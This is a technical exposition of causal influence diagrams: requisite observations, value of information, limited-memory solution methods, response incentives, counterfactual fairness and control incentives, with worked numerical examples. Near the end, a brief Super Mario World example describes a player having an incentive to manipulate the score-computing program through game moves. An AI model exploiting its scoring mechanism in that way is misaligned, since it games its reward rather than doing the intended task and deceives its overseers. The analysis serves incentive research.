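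This mistake can't happen with the requisite test. Suppose the test classified X and Y as nonrequisite, but an active path still joined one of them to the utility when the agent knew neither. Starting from the utility, this path reaches either X or Y first. If it reaches X first, the part up to X doesn't pass through Y, so knowing Y can't block it. The test would then have classified X as requisite when the agent knew Y, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies if the path reaches Y first, and it extends to any number of observations.

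In the two-display example, the graph has an arrow from the bit to the sensor and an arrow from the sensor to each display, and both displays are requisite. If the second display instead copied the first, only the second would be nonrequisite. The minimal reduction keeps at least one display in either case.

### A model that makes a requisite observation valuable

The argument above shows that the test never excludes a useful observation. Everitt and colleagues credit this result to earlier work from 1998 and 2001. They also prove the converse for graphs with one decision, that a requisite observation is material in at least one model with the same graph. A test that excluded more observations using only the graph would therefore be wrong for some models. Two other groups proved the same result independently in 2020.

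The proof constructs a suitable model from two paths, which Carey and colleagues call the control path and the info path. The control path follows the arrows from the decision to a utility node. The info path connects the observation to the same utility node and is active given the decision and the other observations. Both paths exist whenever the observation is requisite.

If the information path has no colliders, the model is a version of the coin bet. The arrows on the path lead away from one node, which holds a fair bit. The other nodes on the path copy this bit, so it reaches both the observation and the utility. The decision is also a bit, and the nodes on the control path copy it. The agent earns 1 point if the two bits match where the paths meet. All variables off the two paths are constant, so the other observations don't help.

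In the grade example, the high school would be a random bit, and education and the grade would both equal it. The program could predict the grade perfectly if it observed the high school, but would be right only half the time if it didn't.

An information path with colliders needs a different model. Each collider must be one of the other observations or have one as a descendant, or the path would be blocked. In this model, each collider is the XOR of its two neighbours on the path. If the collider is not itself an observation, its value is passed down to the descendant that is.

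The smoking example has one collider, the cough. Let smoking and illness be independent fair bits. The employee coughs if exactly one of them is 1. He is well next week if the manager's decision matches the illness bit, and the manager earns 1 point if the employee is well.

| Smoking | Illness | Cough | Best decision about a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
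| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the manager hears a cough but doesn't know whether the employee smokes, the second and third rows are equally likely. Any decision is then right with probability 0.5, and the same is true if there is no cough. But a manager who knows both can work out the illness as smoking XOR cough, and always earns the point. The theorem requires only that some model with this graph makes it valuable to observe smoking, so the model doesn't have to be medically realistic.

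A path with n colliders works in the same way. Let S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ be independent fair bits, where the agent's observation is a copy of S₀ and the best decision is Sₙ. Between each pair of neighbouring bits is a collider Wᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ XOR Sᵢ, which the agent can also observe, directly or through a copy. Then

S₀ XOR W₁ XOR … XOR Wₙ = Sₙ

because every other bit appears twice and cancels out. An agent that sees S₀ can therefore always find the best decision.

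Without S₀, the agent knows only which neighbouring bits differ. Flipping every bit leaves all the colliders unchanged but reverses the best decision. With two colliders, for example, the bit strings 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 both give W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0, but the best decision is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Both cases are equally likely, so no policy can be right more than half the time. The value of information of S₀ is therefore 0.5.

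Everitt and colleagues use the numbers −1 and 1 instead of bits, and multiply them instead of taking the XOR. If two colliders lead to the same observation, their earlier version of the proof lets that observation carry a value from each.

### Why d-connection is not enough

D-connected variables are dependent under at least one distribution, but a model is still needed to show that an observation can be useful for a decision. An observation can be evidence about the utility without being useful, and this can happen in two ways.

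First, the observation may affect how uncertain the utility is, but not its average. For example, it might show whether the agent will receive half a point for certain or toss a fair coin for a whole point. The agent's expected utility is 0.5 in both cases.

Second, the observation may change the expected utility of all the options by the same amount. If the agent gets a bonus of 10 points on sunny days whatever it does, seeing the weather changes how many points it expects, but not what it should do. An observation is valuable only if it can change which option is best, as it does in the XOR model.

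An earlier attempt at a completeness proof overlooked this difference. In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (first presented in 1999), Nielsen and Jensen (2013) studied influence diagrams that leave the order of some decisions open. They call a variable required for a decision if the optimal strategy depends on it in at least one model, and give graphical rules meant to identify all such variables.

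Everitt and colleagues find two problems with this work. One is that the main rule tests whether X is d-connected to a relevant utility node given everything the agent knows, including X itself. Any set that contains X d-separates X from everything else, so the rule, taken literally, would miss that the high school matters in the grade example. Removing X from the set of known variables fixes this.

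The second problem is more serious. Nielsen and Jensen argue that X is required if it changes the probabilities of the variables that determine a relevant utility. But X can change those probabilities without changing the expected utility or the best choice. For this direction of their theorem, they say only that the proof "is apparent from the examples". Their examples contain models in which an observation changes the best choice, but a general proof has to provide such a model for every graph that passes the test. The XOR construction does this for graphs with one decision.

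### Admitting value and having it

A graph admits value of information for a variable if at least one model with that graph gives the variable a positive value of information. The grade graph admits it for the high school, but if all schools in a particular country were equally good, knowing the high school would not help the program there, even though the graph would be the same. A nonrequisite observation has no value of information in any model with the graph.

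Changing a single number can give an observation value or take that value away. In the manager's original problem, one employee in five is ill, and a visit by an ill employee is worth 30 points before the deduction for the visit. Suppose half of all employees smoke, whether or not they are ill, and smokers always cough, while non-smokers cough as often as before.

A smoker's cough is then no evidence of illness, so sending him to the doctor is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 points on average, minus the cost of the visit. If the visit costs 4 points, the manager should send everyone who coughs, and knowing who smokes is worth nothing. If it costs 8 points and the manager can't tell who smokes, he should still send everyone who coughs, because 29% of them are ill. But if he knows who smokes, he can leave out the smokers and save 2 points on each. Since half the employees smoke, this knowledge is worth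 1 point per employee.

In a simpler example, an agent again guesses a hidden bit, now using sensors that are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The path sensor ← bit → points is always active, so every sensor is requisite.

| Number of sensors | Best probability of a correct guess | Gain from the last sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.096 |

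Two sensors are both right with probability 0.64 and disagree with probability 0.32. When they disagree, the agent is right half the time whatever it does. Its total probability of being right is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, the same as with one sensor.

A third sensor breaks the tie. All three are right with probability 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so following the majority gives 0.896. The second and third sensors are therefore worth 0.096 together, although the second is worth nothing without the third. An agent that added one sensor at a time and stopped when the next one was worth nothing would miss this gain.

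The two sensors don't have to be equally accurate for the second to have no value. If the first is right 80% of the time and the second 70%, the agent should follow the first whenever they disagree, so the second never improves the guess. The same is true if the second sensor's accuracy is anywhere between 50% and 80%. By contrast, d-connected variables can be independent by accident, but only if the probabilities balance exactly.

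Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can indicate an incentive to observe a variable when the agent has none. Christopher Meek showed that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all distributions that fit the graph, and they suggest that this result could probably be extended to incentives. The two sensors are a counterexample to that extension for the value of information, because the second sensor is worthless over a whole range of accuracies. Finding out whether a requisite observation is valuable in a particular model requires comparing the best policies with and without it.

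## Ignorable observations when decisions follow one another

A diner sees how a coin lands, orders a drink, and later orders a dish while remembering the coin and the drink. The diner's enjoyment of each item depends only on the order for that item, not on the coin or the other order. The graph has the arrows coin → drink, coin → dish and drink → dish, plus an arrow from each order to its own utility node.

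The coin is useless, but the requisite test doesn't show this if one starts with the drink. Because of the arrow drink → dish, the enjoyment of the dish descends from the drink order, so the test includes it. The path coin → dish → enjoyment of the dish is active because the diner might choose the dish based on the coin, so the coin is requisite for the drink.

Starting with the dish order gives a different result. Given the dish order, the coin and the drink order are both d-separated from the enjoyment of the dish, so one can remove both links into the dish order. Without those links, the drink order affects only the enjoyment of the drink. The coin is then nonrequisite for the drink order, so one can remove the link between them too.

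Removing nonrequisite links is safe however many decisions there are. If the agent's rules at the other decisions stay fixed, those decisions behave like chance nodes, and the argument for a single decision applies. An agent following an optimal policy can therefore replace its rule at one decision with a rule that ignores the nonrequisite observation, and lose no expected utility.

### Limited memory and the reduction algorithm

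Decision analysts traditionally assumed full recall, which they called "no forgetting". Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped this assumption when they introduced limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*.

In their example, a breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. Once a month, a vet runs an unreliable test for a disease and decides whether to treat the pig. Treatment costs money, but a healthy pig sells for more. If the breeder keeps no individual records, the vet knows only the latest test result, so each of the three treatment decisions has one information link. With full records, the third decision has five links, from three test results and two earlier treatment decisions. For yes-or-no variables, its policy table grows from 2 rows to 32.

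In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013, first presented in 2000), Nilsson and Lauritzen start from a diagram with full recall and remove as many links as possible. They first draw every memory link. Then, working from the last decision to the first, they remove the links to each decision from all its nonrequisite observations.

One of their examples has four decisions, d₁ to d₄, four utility nodes, u₁ to u₄, and a chance node r₄ that the agent sees before the last decision.

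| Decision | Known with full recall | Utility nodes it affects when the algorithm reaches it | Links removed | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₄ | d₁, d₂, d₃, r₄ | u₂, u₄ | d₁, d₃ | d₂, r₄ |
| d₃ | d₁, d₂ | u₁ | d₁ | d₂ |
| d₂ | d₁ | Not needed here | None | d₁ |
| d₁ | Nothing | Not needed here | None | None |

At the start, d₃ also affects u₂ and u₄, because the agent remembers d₃ when it chooses d₄. The path d₁ → d₄ → u₄ would then make d₁ requisite for d₃. Removing the two links into d₄ cuts this connection, so the algorithm can then remove d₁ → d₃.

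The algorithm removes three of the seven links. This also makes the problem easier to solve. The cost of the calculation depends mainly on the largest group of variables that it has to handle together, and in this example Nilsson and Lauritzen's method needs groups of at most four variables, compared with six for an older method. If each variable had ten values, that would mean tables with 10,000 entries instead of a million. (Their method usually needs more steps to pass results between the groups.)

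A single pass in a different order can leave some nonrequisite links in place, as happens when one starts with the diner's drink. But the order makes no difference if one repeats the test until no nonrequisite link remains. Suppose that two links are nonrequisite. If they lead to different decisions, deleting one can only close paths, so the other remains nonrequisite. If they lead to the same decision, the argument from the single-decision case shows that neither observation becomes useful when the agent loses the other. One removal therefore never prevents another, and every complete series of removals ends in the same graph, the minimal reduction.

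### Optimising one decision at a time

For a vet without records, the best treatment rule for the third month depends on the rules for the first two. Treatment affects a pig's health in later months, so the probability that a pig with a positive test in the third month is sick depends on how readily the vet treated pigs in the first two.

A graph is soluble if this can't happen. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define this by giving each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, a policy node, which stands for the rule that the agent follows there. The graph is soluble if one can put the decisions in an order D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every i,

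{Π₁, …, Πᵢ₋₁} is d-separated from the utility nodes that descend from Dᵢ, given Dᵢ and its observations

In other words, once the agent knows what it observes and chooses at Dᵢ, learning its earlier rules would tell it nothing more about the utilities it can still affect.

One can solve a soluble diagram by working backwards from the last decision. Nilsson and Lauritzen first assume that the agent makes its earlier choices at random, with every option equally likely. They prove that the best rule for the last decision under this assumption is also best for any other way of making those choices. They then turn the decision into a chance node that follows this rule, and move to the decision before it.

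Full recall implies solubility. Any path from an earlier policy node Πⱼ starts with Πⱼ → Dⱼ. If it then follows an arrow out of Dⱼ, it is blocked at Dⱼ, because the agent remembers that decision. If it instead goes back to one of Dⱼ's observations, it is blocked at that observation, which the agent also remembers. Every path from Πⱼ to a utility node is therefore blocked.

But a graph can be soluble without full recall. In *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams*, Zhang, Qi and Poole (2013) describe an oil prospector who chooses a seismic test, decides whether to drill, and then chooses how to sell the oil. The prospector knows the type of test and its result when deciding whether to drill, and knows the market and the amount and quality of the oil produced when choosing how to sell it. By then, the test result is irrelevant,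 because it was only evidence about the oil. The prospector can forget it, and one can still find the best rule for each decision separately, starting with the sale.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to turn diagrams of this type into a Markov decision process (MDP) by combining everything the agent knows at each decision into a single state. The prospector's state is empty before the test, contains the test and its result before drilling, and contains the oil and the market before the sale.

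Insoluble diagrams are much harder to solve. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) proves that finding the best policy for a limited-memory diagram is NP-hard, even when each variable has few values and the graph is almost tree-like. An algorithm that was fast for all such diagrams would therefore also solve many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Exact solutions are still sometimes feasible. Mauá and colleagues tested an algorithm on random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible solutions.

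### What an agent needs to remember over time

The reduction algorithm shows how much memory is useful in a dynamic decision network. With full recall, a ten-step MDP has 100 information links, of which 19 lead to the tenth action.

The tenth action affects only the tenth reward, which depends on the tenth state and that action. Given these, everything earlier is nonrequisite, so the algorithm removes 18 links. The ninth action affects the ninth and tenth rewards, and given the ninth state, earlier states and actions provide no further information about either. The algorithm continues backwards through the remaining actions, leaving ten links, one from each state to the action at the same step.

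The order of testing matters here too. If one tested the ninth action first, all the earlier states would appear requisite, because the agent could still remember and react to them at the tenth step.

The result is different under partial observation. An old observation Oₖ is connected to a later reward Rₜ by the path

Oₖ ← Sₖ → Sₖ₊₁ → … → Sₜ → Rₜ

The states on this path are latent, so nothing the agent knows can block it. Every past observation therefore stays requisite. (A belief state can replace them, but only because the agent has already calculated it from them.)

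Whether the algorithm keeps links from past actions depends on what those actions affect. In the hidden-bit problem, guesses don't affect the bit, so the algorithm removes all links from earlier guesses, leaving 55 of the 100 links in a ten-step network. If actions change the latent state, as treatments change a pig's health, the algorithm keeps all 100 links.

### The completeness theorem

The reduction never removes a useful observation, but this leaves open whether it keeps too many. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that for chance nodes in soluble graphs it doesn't. Let X be a chance node with a link to a decision D. Their theorem says that

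X has positive value of information for D in at least one model with this graph if and only if the minimal reduction contains X → D

For instance, if the vet keeps full records, there is a model in which the first month's test result is useful in the third month, whatever else the vet knows by then. If old results are useless for a particular disease, the reason must be the probabilities or utilities. The theorem also applies to a variable that the agent can't currently see, provided the graph is still soluble after one adds the link.

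Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to a model in which a person suggests an action to an AI system at each step. They find that the system can gain from observing the suggestions, because these can contain information about later rewards. This agrees with an earlier claim that such a system can learn from people's orders what they value. Van Merwijk and colleagues also added the criterion to PyCID, an open-source Python library.

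The proof of the theorem must construct a suitable model for every link that survives the reduction. For a single decision, a model in which the agent has to match a hidden bit was enough, but with two decisions, the later one can make this construction fail.

Suppose that an agent sees a coin and makes a choice D₁. A later decision D₂ depends on a copy of D₁ and on the coin, and the agent earns a point if D₂ matches the coin. The control path runs from D₁ through D₂ to the points, so the agent could use D₁ to pass on what the coin shows. However, observing the coin at D₁ has no value in this model, because the agent can make any choice at D₁ and still copy the coin at D₂.

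The solution is to give the agent a reason to use D₁'s value at D₂. Carey and colleagues explain the construction with strings of bits, which one can picture as two envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, each containing a random bit. At D₁, the agent chooses an envelope to open and then sees the bit inside. At D₂, it names an envelope and says which bit that envelope contains. It earns one point if the statement is true, and another if the coin selected the envelope it named.

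If the agent sees the coin before D₁, it opens the selected envelope and always earns 2 points. If it sees the coin only before D₂, it opens the wrong envelope half the time. It then does best to name the selected envelope and guess the contents, for an expected 1.5 points. Its overall expected utility is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75

so seeing the coin before D₁ is worth 0.25 points.

This model uses two information paths. The first, coin → points, rewards the agent for naming the selected envelope. The second runs from the opened envelope's number to the bit the agent sees, then back to the hidden contents and forward to the points, and it rewards the agent for naming the envelope it opened. Without the second path, D₂ wouldn't have to depend on D₁.

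### Trees of systems and homomorphisms

For longer series of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues organise the paths into systems. Each system belongs to one information link X → D and contains a control path from D to a utility node, an information path from X to the same node, and, for each collider on the information path, a path from that collider to D. The single-decision proof uses these same paths.

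The proof starts with a system for the link that must be made valuable. If one of the system's paths passes through another information link, that link gets its own system, and so on until every information link on every path has one. The result is a tree of systems, which has three in the envelope game. The first is for the link from the coin to D₁, and the second is for the link from the opened envelope's number to D₂. The bit that the agent sees is a collider on the second system's information path, so the link from the bit to D₂ needs a third system. The third system's information path is the last part of the second's, from the bit through the hidden contents to the points.

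In a complicated graph, one node may belong to several systems and have a different task in each. Van Merwijk and colleagues avoid interference by copying such nodes. They construct a model on the larger graph and then translate it back to the original. The translation relies on a homomorphism, a map from the nodes of the larger graph to those of the original that meets four conditions:

- A node and its copies have the same type.
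- Every arrow in the larger graph corresponds to an arrow in the original, or joins two copies of the same node.
- Every copy of a decision has links from all copies of that decision's observations.
- If a decision has two copies, an arrow joins them.

When the copies merge, a node's value becomes a list of its copies' values, and the utilities of copied utility nodes are added. The last two conditions ensure that the merged decision has exactly the information its copies had and can coordinate its choices in the same way. Each policy in the larger graph therefore corresponds to one in the original with the same expected utility, so an observation that is valuable in the larger graph is also valuable in the original.

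Van Merwijk and colleagues copy nodes and prune arrows other than information links to get a graph in which they can analyse each system separately. They then reason backwards from the last decision. To earn full utility, it has to pass on what it observes. Given that it does so, the decision before it has to do the same, and so on back to the original decision D, which therefore needs X.

### Remembering one's own choices

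The theorem doesn't cover links from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, first at D₁ and then at D₂, and earns a point if the choices match. The arrows are D₁ → D₂, D₁ → points and D₂ → points. The first choice is requisite for the second because D₁ directly affects the points. But the agent can plan to choose 1 both times, so it doesn't need to observe its first choice.

The same is true in every model with this graph. Some optimal policy is deterministic, and since the agent has no observations at D₁, such a policy fixes D₁ in advance. The agent therefore gains nothing by remembering D₁, even though the reduction does not remove the link.

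This applies to the oil prospector too. The type of test is requisite for the drilling decision, because the same result can mean different things after different tests. But a prospector who plans ahead always chooses the same test and can build that choice into the drilling rule. In Nilsson and Lauritzen's example with four decisions, three of the four remaining links come from earlier decisions. An agent could ignore all three without lowering its expected utility, because only r₄ can give it information that it didn't have when it made its plan.

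Such links can still help one work out the plan. With the link D₁ → D₂, the matching game is soluble. One finds the best second choice for each first choice, then the best first choice. Without the link, the best rule for each decision depends on the rule for the other, so one has to consider both rules together.

To handle these cases, one can count a decision as known if everything the agent observed when making it is known. Carey and colleagues call such decisions implied, a term from Lee and Bareinboim. A decision without observations is always implied. In the matching game, D₁ is therefore known at D₂ even without a link, so the link adds no information. Likewise, an agent that remembers all its observations can work out its past actions from its policy.

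### Actions as messages

Remembering a past action can be valuable if the agent has forgotten the observation behind it. Carey and colleagues give an example with four nodes. A fair coin Z affects a first decision X, the agent sees X when it makes a second decision X′, and the points depend on X′ and Z:

Z → X → X′ → points ← Z

For example, an agent might see a coin, press one of two buttons marked "heads" and "tails", and later have to name the side that landed face up. By then the agent has forgotten the coin but can see which button it pressed. The button has no other effect. The agent earns 1 point if its later answer, X′, matches the coin.

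If the person presses the button for the side that landed, and later names the side on that button, the expected utility is 1. Without the link X → X′, the person has to guess at the second decision, and the expected utility is 0.5. Seeing the past action therefore raises expected utility by 0.5.

The graph is insoluble because the meaning of the button depends on the rule for pressing it. The expected utilities of some combinations of rules are as follows.

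| Rule for the button | Name the side on the button | Name the other side | Always name heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the side that landed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Press the other side | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always press heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two codes work equally well, but both decisions have to use the same one. Suppose that the person always presses heads and always names heads. Changing only the rule for the button doesn't help, because the second decision doesn't depend on the button. Changing only the second rule doesn't help either, because the button carries no information. A method that improves one decision at a time would stop at 0.5, although 1 is possible.

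If the person remembered the coin, the graph would be soluble and the button would be nonrequisite. The first guess in the hidden-bit problem can serve as a message in the same way.

### Lee and Bareinboim's criterion

Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020) gives the most powerful known graphical test for insoluble graphs. They study problems in which an agent chooses which variables to act on and what to observe when acting on them. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that controlling every available variable isn't always best. For example, if employees visited the doctor exactly when they were ill, leaving the decision to them would be worth 83.2 points, while a manager who couldn't tell who was ill would get at most 80 by giving orders.

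The requisite test examines one link at a time. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion can remove several observations from several decisions at once. It has three separation and ordering conditions:

1. Given the choices at these decisions and the observations that the agent keeps, the rules for the decisions are d-separated from the outcome.
2. Each observation that the agent keeps is d-separated from the earlier rules, the earlier variables to be ignored and certain background variables, given the earlier choices and the earlier observations that it keeps.
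3. In the order that defines "earlier", each decision comes after its observations and before everything it affects.

In the first two conditions, implied decisions also count as known. If all three hold, the ignored variables affect the outcome only as a source of randomness for the agent's choices. Since a random choice can't do better than the best fixed one, the agent can plan with suitable fixed values for the background variables. A fourth condition ensures that the agent can fill in every missing observation from these values and the remaining observations. The agent can then do equally well without the ignored variables.

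In the matching game, this criterion correctly shows that the agent can forget its first choice. The agent makes that choice without any observations, so the choice is implied and the first condition holds. The second condition also holds because there are no other observations to test. The agent can work out its first choice from its plan.

For the button, the first condition fails. The rule for naming a side is connected to the points by

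rule → named side ← button ← coin → points

and knowing the named side opens this path. The criterion therefore doesn't remove the link, which is correct because the link can be worth 0.5 points.

Carey and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary in a wide class of graphs. They assume that every decision can affect the outcome, that every observation passes the requisite test, and that the first condition fails for every observation. Every observation, including those of past actions, is then material in at least one model with that graph. The condition must fail throughout the graph because the proof, like the one for soluble graphs, relies on other decisions to pass information along.

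The proof also has to limit how much information those decisions can carry. In another version of the envelope game, an agent sees in the morning which envelope a coin selected and which bit is inside, and leaves itself a one-bit note. In the evening, it names either envelope and says what is inside, earning a point if it is right. If it can see the coin again in the evening, it can use the note to record the contents and always be right. If it can't, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.75, because one bit can't record both the envelope's number and its contents. A longer note could record both, so seeing the coin again would not improve the agent's score.

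As of 2024, nobody had proved that the other conditions are necessary. The third is easy to satisfy by itself in any graph without loops, but it is restrictive when combined with the second. In later work on related questions, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* restates the problem of where to act, and *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) considers actions that depend on observed information, in problems where an agent learns which actions bring the highest rewards.

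One obstacle to a full proof is that it is hard to prevent agents from hiding information in their actions. In one of Carey and colleagues' models, the last decision depends on a bit, and the agent can also see a slightly noisy copy of that bit. The best expected utility is 10.99 if the agent sees the bit directly and at most 10.95 if it doesn't. After they add two more decisions that can pass the bit on, the agent can reach 11 in both cases, so direct observation becomes worthless. They don't know whether the observation could be valuable in another model with this larger graph.

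## Incentives to respond to a variable and to control it

Besides the value of information, *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, covers which changes in the world an agent's decision responds to and which variables the agent has a reason to influence. The results apply to graphs with a single decision. Such a graph can describe a program that makes predictions, or it can describe an agent in a Markov decision process if the decision node represents the choice of the agent's whole policy.

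### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if an outside change to X would change the decision in at least one case. In symbols, there is a value x and a setting ε of the noise variables such that

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The definition requires every optimal policy to respond, not just one, because some optimal policies may react to useless information.

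A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction (the graph without nonrequisite information links) has a directed path from X to the decision. A change in X can affect the decision only along directed paths. If every such path passes through an observation the agent doesn't need, some optimal policy ignores those observations and so doesn't respond to X.

For the converse, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the agent must respond to a variable X. In its simplest form, a hidden value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent earns the product of its decision and the hidden value. It observes the hidden value multiplied by X, which is normally 1. If someone sets X to 0, the observation is always 0, so the decision matches the hidden value only by chance and the expected utility falls from 1 to 0. Every optimal policy must therefore make a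 different decision in at least one case when X is set to 0.

The university's grade predictor, in which race affects grades only through the high school, shows how a response incentive differs from the value of information. Suppose applicants are split equally between two racial groups. In group 1, 70% attended school A, as did 20% in group 2, and the rest attended school B. Regardless of race, students from A get a high grade with probability 0.8 and students from B with probability 0.3.

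| What the program sees | Best accuracy | Gain from also seeing race | Applicants whose prediction would change with their race |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.745 | 0 | Half |
| Neither school nor race | 0.525 | 0.1 | None |

A program that is given an applicant's school should predict a high grade for students from A and a low grade for students from B. Race is nonrequisite, as before, so it has no value of information, but it does have a response incentive. Suppose the noise variable for each applicant's school is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that applicants attend A if their number is below 0.7 (in group 1) or below 0.2 (in group 2). For the half of applicants whose number lies between 0.2 and 0.7, a different race would have meant a different school and therefore a different prediction.

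If the program sees neither the school nor race, its best rule is to predict a high grade for everyone, so it can't respond to race. But seeing race would now raise its accuracy to 0.625, because race is evidence about the school.

### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives can be desirable. An AI system should respond to its shutdown button, for instance. A response to race or gender is more troubling, and it is what a definition called counterfactual fairness forbids. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

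P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and all observations o that can occur together with a. The right-hand side is the chance that a person gets decision d. The left-hand side is the chance that the same person would have got it with attribute a′.

If the program predicts a high grade for a group 1 applicant from school A, the applicant's number is below 0.7, and the chance that it is also below 0.2 is 2/7. The applicant would therefore have had only about a 29% chance of the same prediction with a different race, so the program isn't counterfactually fair.

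Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. The "only if" direction holds because, without a response incentive, some optimal policy makes the same decision however the attribute changes, and is therefore counterfactually fair.

For the other direction, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. It may randomise, but changing the attribute can't change which options it might choose. We can put the options in a fixed order and always take the first one the policy might choose. The resulting policy is still optimal and never responds to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

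An older criterion identifies only whether unfairness is possible, by checking whether the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Gender meets this criterion in the grade example because it is an input to the program. But gender is nonrequisite, so an optimal program can ignore it, whereas every optimal program in the numerical example responds to race.

The university could remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the program, but this would lower the accuracy from 0.745 to 0.525. It would also make race valuable to know, so if another input later turned out to be correlated with race, that correlation would be useful to the program.

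Some researchers consider counterfactual fairness too strict, because an attribute may affect a decision through something that is reasonable to consider. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a program that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. In the paper's made-up graph, race affects address, which affects the number of recorded accidents. Age affects accidents, but the program has no access to age or anything that depends on it. Marital status is irrelevant to accidents.

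| Attribute | Response incentive | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | No |
| Age | No | Yes |
| Marital status | No | No |

Carey and colleagues describe a combined test that finds an incentive for unfairness only if an attribute has both properties. The accident predictor passes for all three attributes. The grade predictor also passes, although half of its predictions would change with the applicant's race. One can't tell from the graph whether this is acceptable, because that depends on whether one thinks a university may judge applicants by their school.

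The combined test can, however, distinguish two institutions that react to the same information for different reasons. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues discussed a well-known case at Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. They imagined two universities that look only at an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other uses the choice of department to covertly favour one gender. Only the second would gain from knowing an applicant's gender. An outsider may not know a university's objective, but someone who trains a program knows the program's objective.

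### Value of control

A manager who can't tell who is ill sends everyone to the doctor and scores 80 points per employee. If the manager could also decide who falls ill, everyone would be healthy, nobody would need a visit, and the score would be 90, so control over illness is worth 10 points per employee.

In general, a variable X has positive value of control if

max_π E[∑ U | π] < max_π,g E[∑ U | π, g]

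where g replaces the function for X with another function of the same inputs. Everitt and colleagues (2019) quote an earlier description of this value as the most that a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control the variable's distribution.

Controlling a variable can mean choosing how it depends on its causes, as well as fixing it at one value. Suppose an agent guesses a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, from a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Fixing the sensor's reading at 0 or 1 would lower the agent's success rate to 50%, but making the reading an exact copy of the bit would raise it to 100%. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0, the value of control of the sensor is therefore 0.2.

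A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. To see why the path is necessary, suppose there isn't one and an intervention changes X. Some policy that is optimal after the intervention ignores all nonrequisite observations. Under that policy X can't affect any utility, so the policy would achieve the same utility without the intervention.

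If the path does not pass through the decision, one can build a model in which X is normally 0 and each node on the path copies it, so setting X to 1 adds a point. If the path does pass through the decision, one can reuse the model in which X multiplies an observation. X is normally 0 there, and setting it to 1 gives the agent the information it needs.

The program that recommends calories from a step count shows both kinds of control. More physical activity would improve the person's fitness directly. Better firmware for the fitness tracker would improve it indirectly, because a more accurate step count leads to better recommendations. A better estimate of walking distance would not help, because an optimal program can ignore it.

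Everitt and colleagues originally called a positive value of control an intervention incentive. They avoided the term "control incentive" because an agent can control only what its decisions affect, while an intervention can come from outside the model. By the following year, Carey and colleagues considered the concept a poor guide to behaviour. A chess program, for example, always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring it about. Carey and colleagues introduced a narrower concept, limited to what a decision can influence, and the older one is now called value of control.

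Value of control, the broader concept, is still useful when the graph might be wrong. Everitt and colleagues mention that certain sequences of moves can make the game Super Mario World run arbitrary code. A graph of the intended game would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that calculates the score. The score still has value of control, so a player who found a way to influence that program through moves would have a reason to use it.

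### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence a variable and that this influence matters for its utility. The formal definition uses the nested counterfactuals introduced earlier. X has such an incentive if, for every optimal policy, there are observations o that can occur and an alternative decision d for which

E[∑ U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[∑ U | o]

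The right-hand side is the expected utility when the agent follows its policy. On the left, the agent makes the same decision, but X takes the value it would have had under d. Statisticians call the difference a natural indirect effect.

The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through X. If the decision can't affect X, then X_d equals X and the two sides are the same. If X can't affect any utility, replacing its value makes no difference either. When the path exists, it is easy to build a model with the incentive. Each node on the path copies the one before it, so an agent that chooses 1 earns 1 point, but would earn 0 if X took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0.

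*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, illustrates the difference between the properties with a single-action Markov decision process. The table combines this example with the earlier ones.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the action | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
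| State after the action | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race, if the grade predictor sees the high school | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gym clothes made dirty by exercise, if the calorie program can't see them | Yes | No | No | No |
| Walking distance estimated from the step count | No | No | No | No |

These entries show which incentives each graph allows. In a particular model, an instrumental control incentive can exist even though the value of control is zero. For example, if a heater can already make a room as warm as its owner would like, the owner gains nothing from being able to set the temperature directly. But the owner turns the heater on only to warm the room, so the instrumental control incentive remains.

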